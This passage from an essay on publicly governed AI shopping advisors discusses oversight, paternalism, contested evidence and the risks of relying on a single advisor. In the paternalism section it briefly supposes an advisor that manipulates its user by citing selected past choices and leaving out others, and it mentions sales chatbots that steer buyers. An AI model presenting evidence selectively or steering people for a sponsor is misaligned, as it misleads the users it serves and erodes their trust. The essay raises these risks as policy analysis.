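Finnveden gives the Congressional Budget Office as an example of a government body that has avoided this fairly well. It has provided the US Congress with non-partisan analysis since the 1970s, so that Congress depends less on the president's budget office. In a survey of economists that Finnveden cites, more than 30 agreed that the office's forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because rival parties in Congress have stronger reasons to watch the office closely than anyone has to watch a government's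 advice on products such as kettles.

Keeping politicians away entirely also has a drawback. The scientists who built Apertus deliberately kept it largely independent of Swiss political institutions. Sanders and Schneier note that this leaves it without the public oversight that citizens expect of a water or electricity supplier. The Apertus team wrote the charter itself and then surveyed about 140 residents, who agreed with its principles 97% of the time on average. Broad principles tend to get high agreement, so this result is weak evidence of how people would want the model to handle hard cases.

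A sensible arrangement would have parliament set the advisor's subject and budget by law and an independent board control its answers. The law could limit the advisor to questions about products and services. Publishing every change to its instructions would let outsiders see whether anyone had told it to favor, for example, cheap drugs.

### Paternalism

Tarsney's standard compares people's choices with what they themselves would endorse, so a reader who knows the alternatives and still wants the sponsored novel has made no mistake. This answers much of the objection, which some people will raise, that the state has no business telling them what to buy. Tarsney calls the approach "minimal paternalism" because it counters misleading speech with more speech instead of bans.

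An independent advisor still imposes on people who would rather not hear the other side. The imposition is small if they can switch the advisor off in one step and it never blocks a purchase.

A subtler worry is that a personal advisor could use a user's own history in ways most users would find hard to argue with. Queloz imagines one telling its user that they felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Lang replies that strong evidence should be hard to resist, whether it comes from an AI, a diary or thirty friends. Lang is right if the advisor presents the record fairly, but it could cite the 132 occasions and leave out 200 others, so it should let the user see the whole record.

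### Contested truth

The evidence often doesn't settle which product is best, and official advice can be wrong, as Farmaka's on paracetamol may have been.

An advisor can handle many of these cases by saying how strong the evidence is and recommending nothing when it is weak. For novels, it can describe the books that the sales chatbot neglected. It should publish its evidence and let anyone challenge it, including manufacturers. An AI can get a correction to every user the same day, while a pharmacist from a visiting service would have to go back to each doctor.

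Finnveden adds that people will agree on a method more readily before they know which side it will favour. A public body should therefore settle its rules of evidence before the advisor starts to rate products, while no manufacturer has a bad rating to contest.

### Dependence on one advisor

If a whole country relied on one advisor, a single error would reach everyone. Finnveden also worries that people might ask their assistants to shield them from views they dislike and so lose the chance to change their minds. In shopping, the equivalent would be an advisor that stopped showing brands the user had once rejected.

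Some design choices reduce this risk. Current AI, an international partnership for public AI, built an experimental chatbot on the Apertus model. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, the chatbot doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to stay longer than they need to. It also shows which tools it is using and lets users delete all their data with one click.

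Several advisors would be safer than one. If three advisors each gave wrong advice 10% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of them would be wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three ran on the same model, they would make many of the same mistakes, and the figure could be close to 10%. A public body could pay for one evidence database and let several organisations build advisors on it with different models. Users could switch between advisors if they had the right to take their data with them, as Kapoor and colleagues propose. An error in the shared database would still reach everyone, so most of the expert checking should go into the database.
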